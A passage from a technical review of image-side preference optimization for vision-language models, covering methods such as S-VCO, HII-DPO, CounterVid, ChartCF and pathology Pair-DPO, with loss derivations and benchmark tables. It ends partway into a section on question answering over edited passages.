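In mDPO, the second image is a random crop of less than 20% of the original. Wang and colleagues compared this with three alternatives. The last column gives the share of Bunny's descriptions that mention an object not in the picture.

| Second image | MMHalBench score | Descriptions with a nonexistent object |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated photograph | 2.81 | 40.7% |
| Crop, under 20% | 2.96 | 27.0% |
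| Crop, 20–50% | 2.92 | 33.7% |
| Standard image augmentation | 2.82 | 32.3% |

An unrelated photograph is too easy to reject, and standard augmentation often leaves the answer true. Cropping is a compromise between the two, but like masking, it doesn't make another answer correct. And if a crop happens to keep the object that the answer describes, the loss penalizes a true statement.

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Align*, used a real photograph instead. For each of 11,000 images, they searched the same collection for similar ones. They blanked out the objects, attributes and relationships in a good answer about the first image, then had a vision-language model fill the gaps when given a similar image. This produced a fluent answer that is wrong for the first image. They used that answer as the dispreferred one in ordinary DPO and the similar photograph as the second image in the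 image-side loss.

The gains were small. On POPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture, LLaVA-1.5 improved from 88.1% to 88.7% on the easiest of three versions and by 0.2 points or less on the others. A newer LLaVA model improved from 88.8% to 90.6% on the easiest version. DPO alone reached 88.9%, so nearly all of that gain came from the image-side loss. Both models also did slightly better on most general tests. The photographs carry no traces of editing, but two similar photographs can differ in many ways, and the model gets no indication of which difference matters.

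Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, returned to minimal edits. Their training set has about 11,000 pairs of images that differ in one object, one attribute, the number of objects or their left-right position. Software generated or edited the images for the first three types. The researchers kept only pairs with high similarity under the model's own image encoder and low similarity under a second encoder that is better at visual detail. GPT-4o then turned each pair's captions into a shared question with two answers.

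Their method, S-VCO, compares each image with no image at all, written $\varnothing$:

$$\mathcal{L}(m_w, y_w, m_l) = -\ln\sigma\Big(\beta_1\big[g(m_w,q,y_w) - g(\varnothing,q,y_w)\big]\Big) - \ln\sigma\Big(\beta_2\big[g(\varnothing,q,y_w) - g(m_l,q,y_w)\big]\Big)$$

The first term rewards the model for assigning the answer a higher probability with the right image than with no image, and the second for assigning it a lower probability with the wrong image than with no image. S-VCO adds $\mathcal{L}(m_l, y_l, m_w)$, the same loss for the other answer with the images swapped, so each image is right for one answer and wrong for the other.

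The reversal blocks a shortcut. Suppose a model only detects editing, and raises its score by $s$ for every training answer when the image looks natural. The one-sided loss falls as $s$ grows. If $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = \beta$, the reversed loss adds a matching penalty, and the part of the total that depends on $s$ is

$$-\ln\sigma(\beta s) - \ln\sigma(-\beta s)$$

This is smallest at $s = 0$, so detecting the edit alone gains nothing.

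Wu and colleagues tested S-VCO on nine measures from standard benchmarks. For LLaVA-Next-Interleave, their newer base model, the average relative improvement was 8.6%, or 6.0% without the reversed loss. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images and answers from both sides of every pair lowered the average by 2.0%. The model's score on science questions, which it could answer almost as well without images, fell from 74.8% to 73.9%, but the older LLaVA-1.5 gained slightly on them. Training mixed all four edit types, so the results can't show whether, for instance, learning from replaced objects helps a model count.

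### Removing what the scene suggests

An image of a kitchen with the sink masked is a harder example than a random crop, because the rest of the picture suggests a sink. *HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds its training data from such images. An object detector, GroundingDINO, looks for 80 common kinds of object in a photograph. The program masks one kind and reruns the detector, repeating until it finds no more objects of that kind. The model to be trained then describes the masked image ten times, and the image stays in the set only if at least five descriptions mention the missing object.

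To make preference pairs, the model describes these images one sentence at a time, and the detector checks the objects each sentence names. Each pair has two possible next sentences after the same opening, one accurate and one that names an object the detector can't find. Unlike mDPO, the main method then applies ordinary DPO to the two sentences, with the masked image as input, and doesn't use the original photograph in the loss.

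A model can therefore improve without looking at the image, simply by mentioning sinks less often. Yang and colleagues' own analysis allows for this. They divide the odds that a model claims a sink into evidence and prior, where $v$ is the image and $x$ is the text so far:

$$\frac{P(\text{sink} \mid v, x)}{P(\text{no sink} \mid v, x)} = \frac{P(v \mid \text{sink}, x)}{P(v \mid \text{no sink}, x)} \times \frac{P(\text{sink} \mid x)}{P(\text{no sink} \mid x)}$$

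Training can sharpen the first ratio or shrink the second. In an example with invented numbers, the evidence ratio favors a sink when one is visible and counts equally against it when the sink is masked.

| Model | Evidence ratio | Prior odds | Claims a masked sink | Claims a visible sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 69% | 97% |
| Sharper use of the image | 20 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 31% | 99% |
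| Weaker prior | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 33% | 89% |

The two changes look almost the same on masked images, and only the visible sinks tell them apart.

For testing, Yang and colleagues made about 800 masked images from a separate set of photographs, keeping only those that misled every model they tried. The next table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. SENTINEL is an earlier method that also trains on single sentences, and the last column shows results with image pairs added to its data. Lower is better in the first four rows, and higher is better in the last four.

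| Test | Untrained | SENTINEL | HII-DPO | SENTINEL with image pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked photos: describes the missing object | 68.6 | 38.8 | 18.8 | 8.6 |
| Masked photos: says "yes" when asked about it | 52.2 | 38.3 | 28.1 | 13.5 |
| Ordinary photos: hallucinated descriptions (Object HalBench) | 52.7 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary photos: hallucinated descriptions (AMBER) | 35.5 | 14.6 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
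| Questions about photos (VQAv2) | 78.5 | 78.4 | 77.8 | 77.0 |
| Reading text in photos (TextVQA) | 58.2 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Science questions (ScienceQA) | 66.8 | 69.2 | 68.6 | 67.9 |
| Mixed skills (MM-Vet) | 31.0 | 32.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

HII-DPO's advantage over SENTINEL is large on masked photographs, where the test uses the same edit as training, and small on ordinary ones. But a model that always answered "no" would score perfectly on the masked questions, because the object is never there. General ability barely changed, and the small drop on VQAv2 suggests that the model hasn't simply stopped affirming things. Its descriptions may still have become shorter and more cautious, and the main results leave out AMBER's coverage score, the measure on which mDPO had made Bunny worse.

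When the program masked objects at random and skipped the ten-description check, 9.3% of Object HalBench descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 4.0% for the full method. The rate was 9.2% when the program masked only once, without running the detector again, and 12.5% when it compared whole descriptions instead of single sentences. Using four prompts per image instead of three lowered the rate to 2.9% but reduced the science score from 68.6% to 67.5%.

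In newer models, the problem was mostly limited to longer descriptions. Qwen2.5-VL answered "yes" to only 3.6% of direct questions about the masked object but mentioned it in 47.0% of descriptions. It could evidently detect that the object was missing but still fell back on the prior when writing at length. HII-DPO reduced the rate in descriptions to 17.4%, while the model's MM-Vet score fell from 72.0 to 69.8.

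The last column of the results table comes from the image-side loss, with the original photograph as $m_w$ and the masked one as $m_l$. This loss reduced hallucination far more than HII-DPO did but lowered all four general scores relative to SENTINEL alone. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to applying the loss to whole answers. If the answer is "a kitchen with a stove, a fridge and a sink", masking the sink makes only one part false, but the loss lowers the probability of the entire sentence, so the model also learns to say less about stoves and fridges. An answer that mentions only the edited object would avoid this.

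In the same comparison, models trained with mDPO and Re-Align scored 47.3% and 48.0% on TextVQA, about ten points below the untrained model. Xing and colleagues had reported a slight gain for Re-Align on that test. Wu and colleagues measured the untrained model at 46.4%, so differences in test settings alone can produce a gap of this size. Re-Align's drop on VQAv2, from 78.5% to 71.9%, is harder to attribute to test settings.

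### Actions in video

A single frame often suggests what someone will do next, and a model may report that action whether or not it happens. In *CounterVid*, Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) generated videos with the same opening frame but different actions. A language model proposed several plausible actions based on a frame from a real video. For each action, an image editor drew the final frame, with up to five attempts, and a video generator filled in about three seconds of movement. Producing the 26,167 preference pairs took about 3,000 hours of processor time.

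Some pairs offer two answers for one video, and 70% offer one answer for two videos. In half of the data, the model must name the action. In the other half, it must give the order of several clips joined together, and the second video contains the same clips in a different order. Ten people checked each of 300 examples, and they rated the example correct in 87.8% of their judgments, ambiguous in 6.8% and wrong in 5.4%.

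The table compares training on the two-answer pairs alone with training on both kinds. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: untrained | Two answers | Both | InternVL3-9B: untrained | Two answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New generated clips | 57.8 | 63.9 | 66.2 | 53.8 | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| Order of events (VidHalluc) | 82.7 | 87.8 | 90.5 | 39.3 | 83.5 | 88.8 |
| Unusual events (EventHallusion) | 70.1 | 72.7 | 72.5 | 64.6 | 73.5 | 73.7 |
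| General questions (VideoMME) | 61.4 | 61.4 | 61.5 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 64.7 |
| Matching captions (TempCompass) | 76.2 | 77.6 | 80.2 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 69.5 |

Only the first row tests the training edits on new scenes. Most of the gain there came from the two-answer pairs, although such pairs worked poorly in Wang and colleagues' experiment. They work better here because the wrong answer for one clip is the right answer for another clip of the same scene. No action is a better guess than the others over the whole set, so the model has to use the video.

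The image-side pairs helped most on questions about order, and they also helped with order on VidHalluc, which uses separate videos. They helped hardly at all on unusual events. General ability held steady except in caption matching for InternVL3, where the score fell by seven points. Most of that drop was already present with two-answer training.

Poppi and colleagues trained the same models with an earlier method that makes its second video by cropping and shuffling. This method did much worse, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on the generated clips fell from 57.8% to 47.5%.

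### Charts redrawn from code

Charts allow cleaner edits than photographs, because changing one number in the plotting code leaves the rest of the image unchanged. In *Learning More from Less*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the code for about 10,000 charts, each with a question, and asked it to change only what determined the answer. This cost $427 including a similarity check, and 98 of 100 pairs passed human inspection. Their method, ChartCF, combines ordinary DPO with the image-side loss and needs only 4,000 of the pairs.

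On CharXiv, a test with charts from scientific papers, Qwen2.5-VL improved from 61.4% to 68.9%. Ordinary training on 300,000 questions from the same source gave 67.4%. The newer Qwen3-VL improved from 73.6% to 75.4%, but its scores on two of the other four tests fell by less than half a point. All five tests use ordinary charts instead of edited pairs, so the training transferred to normal use. The tests don't directly measure sensitivity to edits, and they don't measure any effect on photographs.

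Comparing the charts within each pair mattered more than the exact form of the loss. Training on the original and edited charts as 8,000 separate examples gave only 65.1%, while training on them as 4,000 pairs gave 68.1% with mDPO's loss, 69.3% with S-VCO's and 68.4% with the one-sided version of S-VCO.

Bao and colleagues also tested how small an edit should be. They ranked the pairs by how similar the two charts looked and trained on each half. They then repeated this with edits that also changed irrelevant colors and data points. These are Qwen2.5-VL's CharXiv scores:

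| What changed | All 10,000 pairs | Less similar half | More similar half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what determines the answer | 67.1 | 69.3 | 61.8 |
| Irrelevant details as well | 64.6 | 59.5 | 61.4 |

(The paper prints 56.26 for the 59.5, but its two component scores average 59.46 with the weights that fit the other rows.)

Irrelevant changes to the image hurt training, as the argument for minimal edits predicts. But the most similar pairs were nearly useless, perhaps because the model couldn't see the difference between them. The edits that worked best made a single, easily visible change.

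### When the model detects the edit

An edited photograph may have a blurred patch, odd lighting or a visible mask. In the one-sided image loss, the original is always the preferred image, so a model can succeed by scoring any image that looks altered lower. S-VCO's reversed loss removes that incentive, but a model can still exploit signs of editing if they predict the answer. If every edited picture shows the less usual thing, such as a purple banana, the model can learn to give the usual answer for natural pictures and the unusual one for edited pictures. BERT could have used traces of editing in crowd-edited reviews in the same way.

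HII-DPO's data has a regularity of this kind, since every training image has a mask where a typical object used to be. A model could learn to name fewer objects whenever it sees a mask. In one published example, the trained model describes the area around a tree trunk as black, probably because it is describing the mask. Learning to respond to masks in this way could explain some of the improvement on masked test images. It can't explain the improvement on ordinary photographs, which have no masks, but a weaker prior could.

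Visual flaws reveal less about the right answer in the other two datasets. The same code draws both charts in a ChartCF pair. In CounterVid, the same generator produces both videos. Its ordering tasks also use the same clips in both videos, so flaws within a clip can't reveal the right order. In the action tasks, the flaws may still differ between actions, and Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that a model might use them.

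The matched control proposed earlier for contrast sets would test for this shortcut. In the kitchen example, the program would mask a same-sized patch of bare wall instead of the sink. A model that reacts to masks might then fail to mention the sink, even though it is visible.

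## Preference pairs built from real pathology slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin, stained slices of tissue. A scan of one slide can hold billions of pixels, and several vision-language models now answer questions about such scans. In *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether 17 models use the slide when they answer. They took 129 lymph node slides from CAMELYON16, a public collection, and asked each model whether cancer had spread to the node. Each model answered under three conditions, in which it received a blank image, the whole slide, or the region that experts had marked as cancer.

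A model that uses the tissue should do better with the slide than with a blank image, and better still with the marked region. Most of the models gave almost the same answers in all three conditions. Their accuracy with the slide alone would not have shown this. The test set has 80 slides without cancer and 49 with it, according to *A generalized deep learning framework for whole-slide image segmentation and analysis*, so a model that always answers "no" is right 62% of the time.

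*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, found a similar result on other questions. It tested SlideChat, an assistant for whole slides, which answered 74.8% of 1,227 questions correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it. Giving it the wrong slide made no measurable difference. SlideChat's language model scored 43.5% before its pathology training, so the gain of about 31 points without the slide apparently came from learning regularities in the questions and answers.

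*Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, reports larger gains from images, but it used pictures of small tissue regions instead of whole slides. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 76.0% with images and 53.5% without them. But on one test, the specialist pathology model Patho-R1 beat the general model it was built from by 11.5 points with images and by 17.3 points without them, so its training had improved its ability to answer without the image more than its use of the image.

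### A second patient instead of an edit

The methods in the previous section would be hard to apply to slides. An image editor can remove a sink from a kitchen, but a tumor's grade depends on how abnormal its cells and structure look across the tissue. Models also receive a slide as thousands of separate tiles, so an edit would have to be consistent across them.

Zhang and colleagues paired real slides from different patients whose pathology reports differ on a finding. These reports record the same standard findings for many patients, including necrosis (dead tissue), invasion of blood or lymph vessels, and whether the tumor reaches the edge of the removed tissue. For example, they matched a breast cancer slide whose report records necrosis with one whose report rules it out. Both slides have the same question and cancer type, and the same hospital supplied the tissue.

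Matching slides by hospital prevents a model from using the hospital as a clue to the finding. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, and a simple classifier could identify the hospital from standard slide features with a score of 0.955, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If necrosis were more common at one hospital, a model could learn to recognize that hospital's stain instead of the necrosis.

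The same clue can inflate test scores. In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) traced patients through the public datasets. One training set included 92.3% of the patients in one popular test and all the patients in another. In a third dataset, no patient appeared in both the training and test sets, but every hospital in the test set also appeared in the training set.

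The new benchmark, CleanSlide, therefore keeps both patients and hospitals separate. It has 148,654 four-option questions about 9,985 slides, covering 32 types of cancer, all from the public Cancer Genome Atlas. A language model rewrote 25,496 questions because the correct option was the longest, and 12,534 because the wording gave away the answer. The model could still answer 41% of the questions without the slides, while guessing would get 25%. Zhang and colleagues kept those questions, for the reason given in the first section.

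The labels are less certain than those of a good edit. A report describes everything the surgeon removed, while a slide shows one section of it, so necrosis recorded in the report may not appear on the slide. Pathologists reviewed a sample of the questions taken from older benchmarks and judged 85.6% of the answers medically correct. They didn't review the newer questions that a language model extracted from reports, and those questions include the kinds of finding used in the pairs. The paper calls a finding "verified" when the report records it.

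### How the shared context cancels

Let $x_A$ be the slide with necrosis and $x_B$ the slide without it. For the shared question $q$, the correct answers are $y_A$ ("present") and $y_B$ ("absent"). With $g$ and $\beta$ as in the DPO loss, the Pair-DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma\Big(\beta\big[g(x_A,q,y_A)-g(x_B,q,y_A)\big]\Big)-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma\Big(\beta\big[g(x_B,q,y_B)-g(x_A,q,y_B)\big]\Big)$$

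The first term compares the answer "present" on the two slides, and the second does the same for "absent". Each slide matches one answer and contradicts the other, as in S-VCO.

Now write $c$ for everything the slides share: the question, the cancer type and the hospital. Any score can be split into a part $s$ that depends only on the answer and this context, and a remainder $d$ that depends on the particular slide:

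$$g(x,q,y) = s(y,c) + d(y,x,c)$$

In the first term, $s(y_A,c)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$g(x_A,q,y_A)-g(x_B,q,y_A) = d(y_A,x_A,c)-d(y_A,x_B,c)$$

If the model ignores the slides, the two remainders are equal and their difference is zero. Each of the two logarithmic terms then stays at ln 2 = 0.693, as in the kitchen example. To lower these terms, the model must respond differently to the two slides. With $\beta$ = 1, the value used in the paper, a difference of 1 in the right direction gives a term of ln(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.313, and the same difference in the wrong direction gives 1.313. A difference of 1 means training has multiplied the ratio of the answer's probabilities on the two slides by about 2.7.

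Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, also pair real medical images. When their model writes a wrong report about an X-ray, they search for another patient's X-ray that the report would fit. Their loss groups the scores differently, comparing the two reports on each image, so the preferred report changes with the image.

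For the necrosis question, that grouping would compare "present" with "absent" on each slide. If a model ignores the slides and training has increased its preference for "present" by 1, the two terms are 0.313 and 1.313. Their average is 0.813, so this loss discourages a change in the prior. Pair-DPO would stay at 0.693 and leave the prior to be set by the ordinary training questions, which is useful when the prior is real knowledge about how common a finding is.

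The derivation has a gap that *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (Deng, Zou et al., 2026) identifies in earlier image-side losses. In the theory behind DPO, the reward is $\beta g$ plus a term $\beta \ln Z(x)$ that depends only on the input. This term cancels when training compares two answers to one input, but not when it compares one answer under two inputs. In the paper's experiments with photographs, a model trained with this mismatch scored 2.0 points lower than one trained without it when the second image was synthetic, and 0.6 points lower when it was edited. The amounts missing from Pair-DPO's two terms are equal and opposite, so they partly offset each other. The gap doesn't change the value of 0.693 for a model that ignores the slides, but because of it Pair-DPO doesn't exactly fit the preference model from which DPO is derived.

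### Real pairs differ in more than one way

The cancellation covers only what two slides share, and slides from two patients differ in many ways besides one finding. If necrosis is more common in high-grade tumors, the slide with necrosis will more often have the higher grade. A model could then lower the loss by using the slide to recognize the grade instead of the necrosis, but it would give the wrong answer for a low-grade tumor with necrosis. A perfect edit would avoid this problem by adding the necrosis without changing the grade.

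Deng and colleagues give a similar reason for editing photographs. Images retrieved from a database or generated from scratch often differ from the original in style and background, which gives the model an easy way to tell them apart. The team instead changed one detail of each original image. Replacing generated images with these edited ones raised the average score by 0.1 to 1.2 points for each of the six training methods they tested, on both base models. They did not include retrieved images in that comparison.

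Neither kind of pair is better in every setting. Edits can leave traces. Real pairs differ in ways that a model will encounter in use, but some of those differences may correlate with the finding. Matching by hospital and cancer type removes two such differences. Matching by grade as well would remove another but leave fewer pairs.

### Evidence-weighted accuracy

Zhang and colleagues used Pair-DPO to train a model called PairSlide. It follows the design in *SlideChat* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which passes features from every tile of a slide to a language model. PairSlide first learned to write captions and then to answer the CleanSlide training questions. Training used pairs only in the last 2,000 steps, and in about 26% of those.

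To summarize how well a model uses the slide, the paper introduces evidence-weighted accuracy (EWA):

$$\text{EWA} = \text{Acc}_{\text{image}} \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{image}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{blind}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{blind}}}\right)$$

The fraction is the improvement from the image divided by the largest improvement possible. Multiplying by accuracy lowers the score of a model that uses the image but still gets most answers wrong. PairSlide scored 67.35% with the slide and 57.76% with a blank image. The improvement is 9.59 points out of a possible 42.24, a fraction of 0.227. Multiplying this by 67.35 gives a score of 15.29.

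The paper's abstract describes this result as a gain of 15.29% from image evidence, though accuracy rose by 9.6 points. EWA can be used to rank models, but it doesn't measure how many more questions a model answers correctly.

| Model | With image | Blank image | Gain | EWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.06 | 3.06 | 19.00 | 4.32 |
| WSI-LLaVA | 46.62 | 43.44 | 3.18 | 2.62 |
| SlideChat, as released | 44.72 | 41.01 | 3.71 | 2.81 |
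| SlideChat, retrained on CleanSlide | 62.70 | 56.12 | 6.58 | 9.40 |
| PairSlide | 67.35 | 57.76 | 9.59 | 15.29 |

These scores cover 13,717 of the 28,923 test questions. Zhang and colleagues had three general models answer every question without the slide, and kept the questions on which the models' most common answer was wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B was one of the three, so the selection removed most of the questions it could answer without the slide, which lowered both of its scores. Without the slide, it scores far below the 25% expected from guessing, and with the slide it still scores below 25%. Much of its 19-point gain probably comes from the selection. The abstract gives 2.81 as the best EWA of any published model, although Qwen3-VL-8B has 4.32.

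The retrained SlideChat is a fairer comparison, since it was trained on the same questions as PairSlide. Retraining on CleanSlide raised its blind score by 15 points, while the gain from seeing the slide rose only from 3.7 to 6.6 points, so most of the improvement came from better guessing without the slide.

### What the pairs added

PairSlide differs from the retrained SlideChat in more than the pair loss, so a separate experiment isolated the effect of that loss. Every run in the next table started from the same trained model and trained for 2,000 more steps. In the first group, ordinary training used the same slides and questions as Pair-DPO but omitted the preference term, while mDPO used edited slides. In the second group, every step used only the pair loss. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

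| Training | Paired sensitivity | Directional accuracy (%) | EWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.072 [0.067–0.080] | 59.1 [51.9–66.1] | 12.70 [9.91–15.49] |
| Ordinary training | 0.084 [0.080–0.088] | 60.5 [55.4–66.4] | 12.55 [9.70–14.80] |
| With mDPO | 0.090 [0.085–0.096] | 60.7 [54.5–67.0] | 13.94 [10.98–16.91] |
| With Pair-DPO | 0.108 [0.102–0.114] | 65.5 [60.8–70.2] | 15.29 [12.38–18.21] |
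| mDPO loss only | 0.067 [0.062–0.073] | 57.7 [50.0–65.1] | 13.88 [11.13–16.63] |
| Pair-DPO loss only | 0.190 [0.180–0.202] | 64.8 [61.2–68.4] | 16.69 [13.96–19.43] |

Pair-DPO raised PairSlide's EWA from 12.70 to 15.29, so most of it was present before training on pairs. Ordinary training left EWA about the same. The methods' intervals overlap on both EWA and directional accuracy, so these results don't establish that Pair-DPO is better on either measure. The overlap doesn't show that the methods are equal either. They all answered the same questions, so a direct test of the differences could be more precise. The evidence that Pair-DPO improves sensitivity is stronger, because its interval lies above those of ordinary training and mDPO.

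The sensitivities are tiny on a scale that runs to 2. If "present" and "absent" share all the probability, a sensitivity of 0.108 means the probability of "present" differs by an average of 5.4 percentage points between the two slides, compared with 4.2 points after ordinary training. A perfect reader would score below 2 on these pairs because some findings are not visible on the slide, but this doesn't explain why the scores are so close to zero. About a third of PairSlide's answer changes that count toward directional accuracy were in the wrong direction.

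Training on the Pair-DPO loss alone raised sensitivity to 0.190, meaning the model responded more strongly to the difference between slides, but it did not improve directional accuracy. The published comparison does not include plain accuracy for this run. For the final model, Zhang and colleagues mixed pairs with ordinary questions and chose the weight of the pair loss by a rule that excluded any weight that significantly reduced accuracy. In another experiment, sensitivity kept rising as they added more pairs, and even a tenth of the pairs gave better results than ordinary training.

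### Why the edited slides did worse

In this experiment, mDPO made its second image by removing the tiles related to the disease. Zhang and colleagues argue that this creates visible differences unrelated to the finding, so the model can learn to spot missing tiles. They point out that sensitivity was 0.090 when the model trained on mDPO pairs and ordinary questions together, but 0.067 when it trained on mDPO pairs alone, and suggest that the mDPO-only training strengthened this shortcut.

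The explanation is plausible, but the fall in sensitivity is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The run with the mDPO loss alone also lacked ordinary training, which by itself had raised sensitivity from 0.072 to 0.084. Sensitivity after mDPO alone was 0.005 below the starting model's, and the intervals overlap. Training on the edited slides did almost nothing to improve the model on real pairs, but the experiment doesn't clearly show that it made the model worse.

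The comparison also changed more than one thing. Pair-DPO's second slide is real and has a different recorded answer, while a slide with missing tiles is edited and has no report confirming a new answer. Either difference could explain the result. Edits worked well for charts in ChartCF, where changing a number made another answer correct. Separating the two explanations would require edited slides with a known new answer, or real second slides whose answer stays the same.

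The test pairs were also built the same way as Pair-DPO's training pairs, from reports and matched by hospital and cancer type. The patients and hospitals were new, but Pair-DPO had been trained on this kind of difference and mDPO had not.

### Slides from other collections

Zhang and colleagues also tested PairSlide on two collections it was not trained on. The BCNB questions are about breast biopsies from 1,058 patients, and the CPTAC set has only 240 questions.

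| Model | BCNB, with slide | BCNB, blank | CPTAC, with slide | CPTAC, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlideChat | 50.91 | 44.76 | 42.50 | 37.08 |
| EAGLE | 55.64 | 42.81 | 44.17 | 17.50 |
| Quilt-LLaVA | 42.52 | 43.73 | 47.92 | 44.58 |
| PairSlide | 58.98 | 49.41 | 57.64 | 42.36 |

PairSlide was the most accurate of the 11 models on both sets, and its accuracy was higher with the slide than without it, by 9.6 points on BCNB and 15.3 on CPTAC. EAGLE, another pathology model, gained more from the slides (12.8 and 26.7 points), but its accuracy without them was lower than PairSlide's. On CPTAC, PairSlide's interval runs from 51.8% to 63.3% and overlaps Quilt-LLaVA's.

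*Look Beyond the Question* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) later reported BCNB scores of 63.9% for its own model, BeyondPath, and 61.2% for MLLM-HWSI. It gives SlideChat 54.4%, compared with 50.9% in the table above, so the two papers' scores aren't directly comparable. PairSlide's lead holds only among the models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

Neither outside test shows what the pairs contributed. The comparison doesn't include the model that received 2,000 steps of ordinary training, which might have done nearly as well. The paper also doesn't report paired sensitivity or directional accuracy for these slides. PairSlide evidently still makes some use of the slide at new hospitals, but it may have learned to do so from the ordinary questions.

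### The same loss on photographs

Zhang and colleagues also applied Pair-DPO to NaturalBench, the set of real photographs paired so that one question has a different answer for each. Because they trained eight general models afresh on 1,886 NaturalBench pairs, the experiment tests whether the training method works on other images, not whether sensitivity learned from slides carries over to photographs. Each model first had 1,000 steps of ordinary training on the separate questions and photographs, then 800 steps of Pair-DPO or an alternative. They tested the models on 1,182 other pairs, none of whose photographs appeared in training.

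The table gives group accuracy and paired sensitivity for five of the models.

| Model | Group accuracy: untrained | Ordinary training | Pair-DPO | Sensitivity: ordinary training | Pair-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.3 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 1.18 | 1.28 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 31.1 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 1.14 | 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.3 | 32.4 | 33.2 | 1.07 | 1.22 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8.4 | 18.4 | 21.0 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
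| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 14.5 | 24.1 | 28.4 | 0.90 | 1.06 |

Ordinary training on the pairs produced most of the improvement, raising group accuracy by 5.1 to 10.0 points across all eight models. Pair-DPO added another 0.1 to 4.3 points, with the two older LLaVA models gaining the most. It also raised sensitivity by 6% to 25% over ordinary training. Sensitivity was about ten times as high on these photographs as on the slides, probably because the differences between the photographs are much easier to see.

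One alternative used a similar photograph from the collection as the second image, without requiring a different answer. On seven of the eight models, this gave lower group accuracy than ordinary training, and on two, sensitivity was lower than in the untrained model. So using a real second image isn't enough unless the correct answer also changes. None of the alternatives used edited photographs, so the experiment doesn't show whether real pairs are better than edited ones.

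### No finding left out of training

The NaturalBench pairs came from one benchmark and the CleanSlide pairs from one kind of report, so both experiments tested models on the kind of pair they had trained on. BCNB comes closest to a test on new findings. Chen and colleagues built its questions from seven labels: the status of three receptors, the level of one of them, and the tumor's type, molecular subtype and grade. Of these, Zhang and colleagues name only grade as a finding to build pairs from. But PairSlide's ordinary training questions may have covered the others. Without a control, we also can't tell from its overall score whether training on pairs about necrosis helps a model answer questions about receptors.

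No experiment in the main text or appendices tests the model on a finding left out of the training pairs. The existing data would allow such a test. One model could be trained on pairs for necrosis, tumor margins and grade, and another on the same slides without the pair loss. Both would then answer questions about pairs that differ in whether the tumor has invaded blood or lymph vessels. If Pair-DPO taught the model only what necrosis, margins and grade look like, the two models would have about the same directional accuracy.

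## Question answering over edited passages

Researchers can change the evidence for a question by replacing a single name in a passage, which is much easier than editing a pathology slide. They have mostly used such edits to study conflicts between the passage (the evidence) and the model's memory (its prior). Without an edit, the two usually agree, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used.

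In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model answers from the passage or from memory by replacing the answer in the passage and keeping the question. One question was whom the US fought in World War I, and the passage stated that the US declared war on Germany in 1917. When they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", the model still answered "Germany", although the right answer for the edited passage was "Taiwan".

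### Swapping the answer

Entity substitution turns a question $q$, an answer $a$ and a passage $c$ into $(q, a', c')$ by replacing every mention of $a$ in the passage with $a'$. Software finds answers that are people, places, organizations, dates or numbers, and often replaces them with another answer of the same type from the same dataset. As a control that keeps the answer the same, it can also substitute another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". Human graders found 84% of the passages with same-type replacements grammatical and identified the intended answer in 82%, compared with 98% and 91% for the original passages.

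To measure reliance on memory, Longpre and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly before the edit and computed a memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the model gives the original answer after the edit, and $p_s$ is how often it gives the substitute. The ratio leaves out all other answers. A model that gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30% has a ratio of 0.29, although it followed the passage only half the time.

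After training on questions from Google searches, T5, an early language model from Google, rarely gave the new answer in the edited passage more than half the time. It gave the original answer for up to 20% of edited passages, and for up to 75% when trained on news questions instead. Larger versions of T5 gave the original answer more often relative to the new one. Adding edited passages to the training data nearly stopped T5 from giving the original answer and raised its scores on a different dataset by 4% to 7%.

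*Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024), a review, calls entity substitution the most popular test of this conflict and warns that a swap can damage a passage's grammar. A swap can also make the passage contradict itself. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (Ho, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set that changes only the first mention of a name. One of its passages begins with "autonomic" motor neurons but then describes the alpha, beta and gamma types, which are somatic. A model that answers "somatic" may be following that passage more closely than one that answers "autonomic".

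### Passages that don't contain the answer

A search engine often returns a passage on the right topic that doesn't answer the question. Training a model only on swapped answers doesn't teach it to ignore such a passage. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses knowledge-aware fine-tuning, which trains a model on four kinds of input.

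| Passage | Answer that training rewards |
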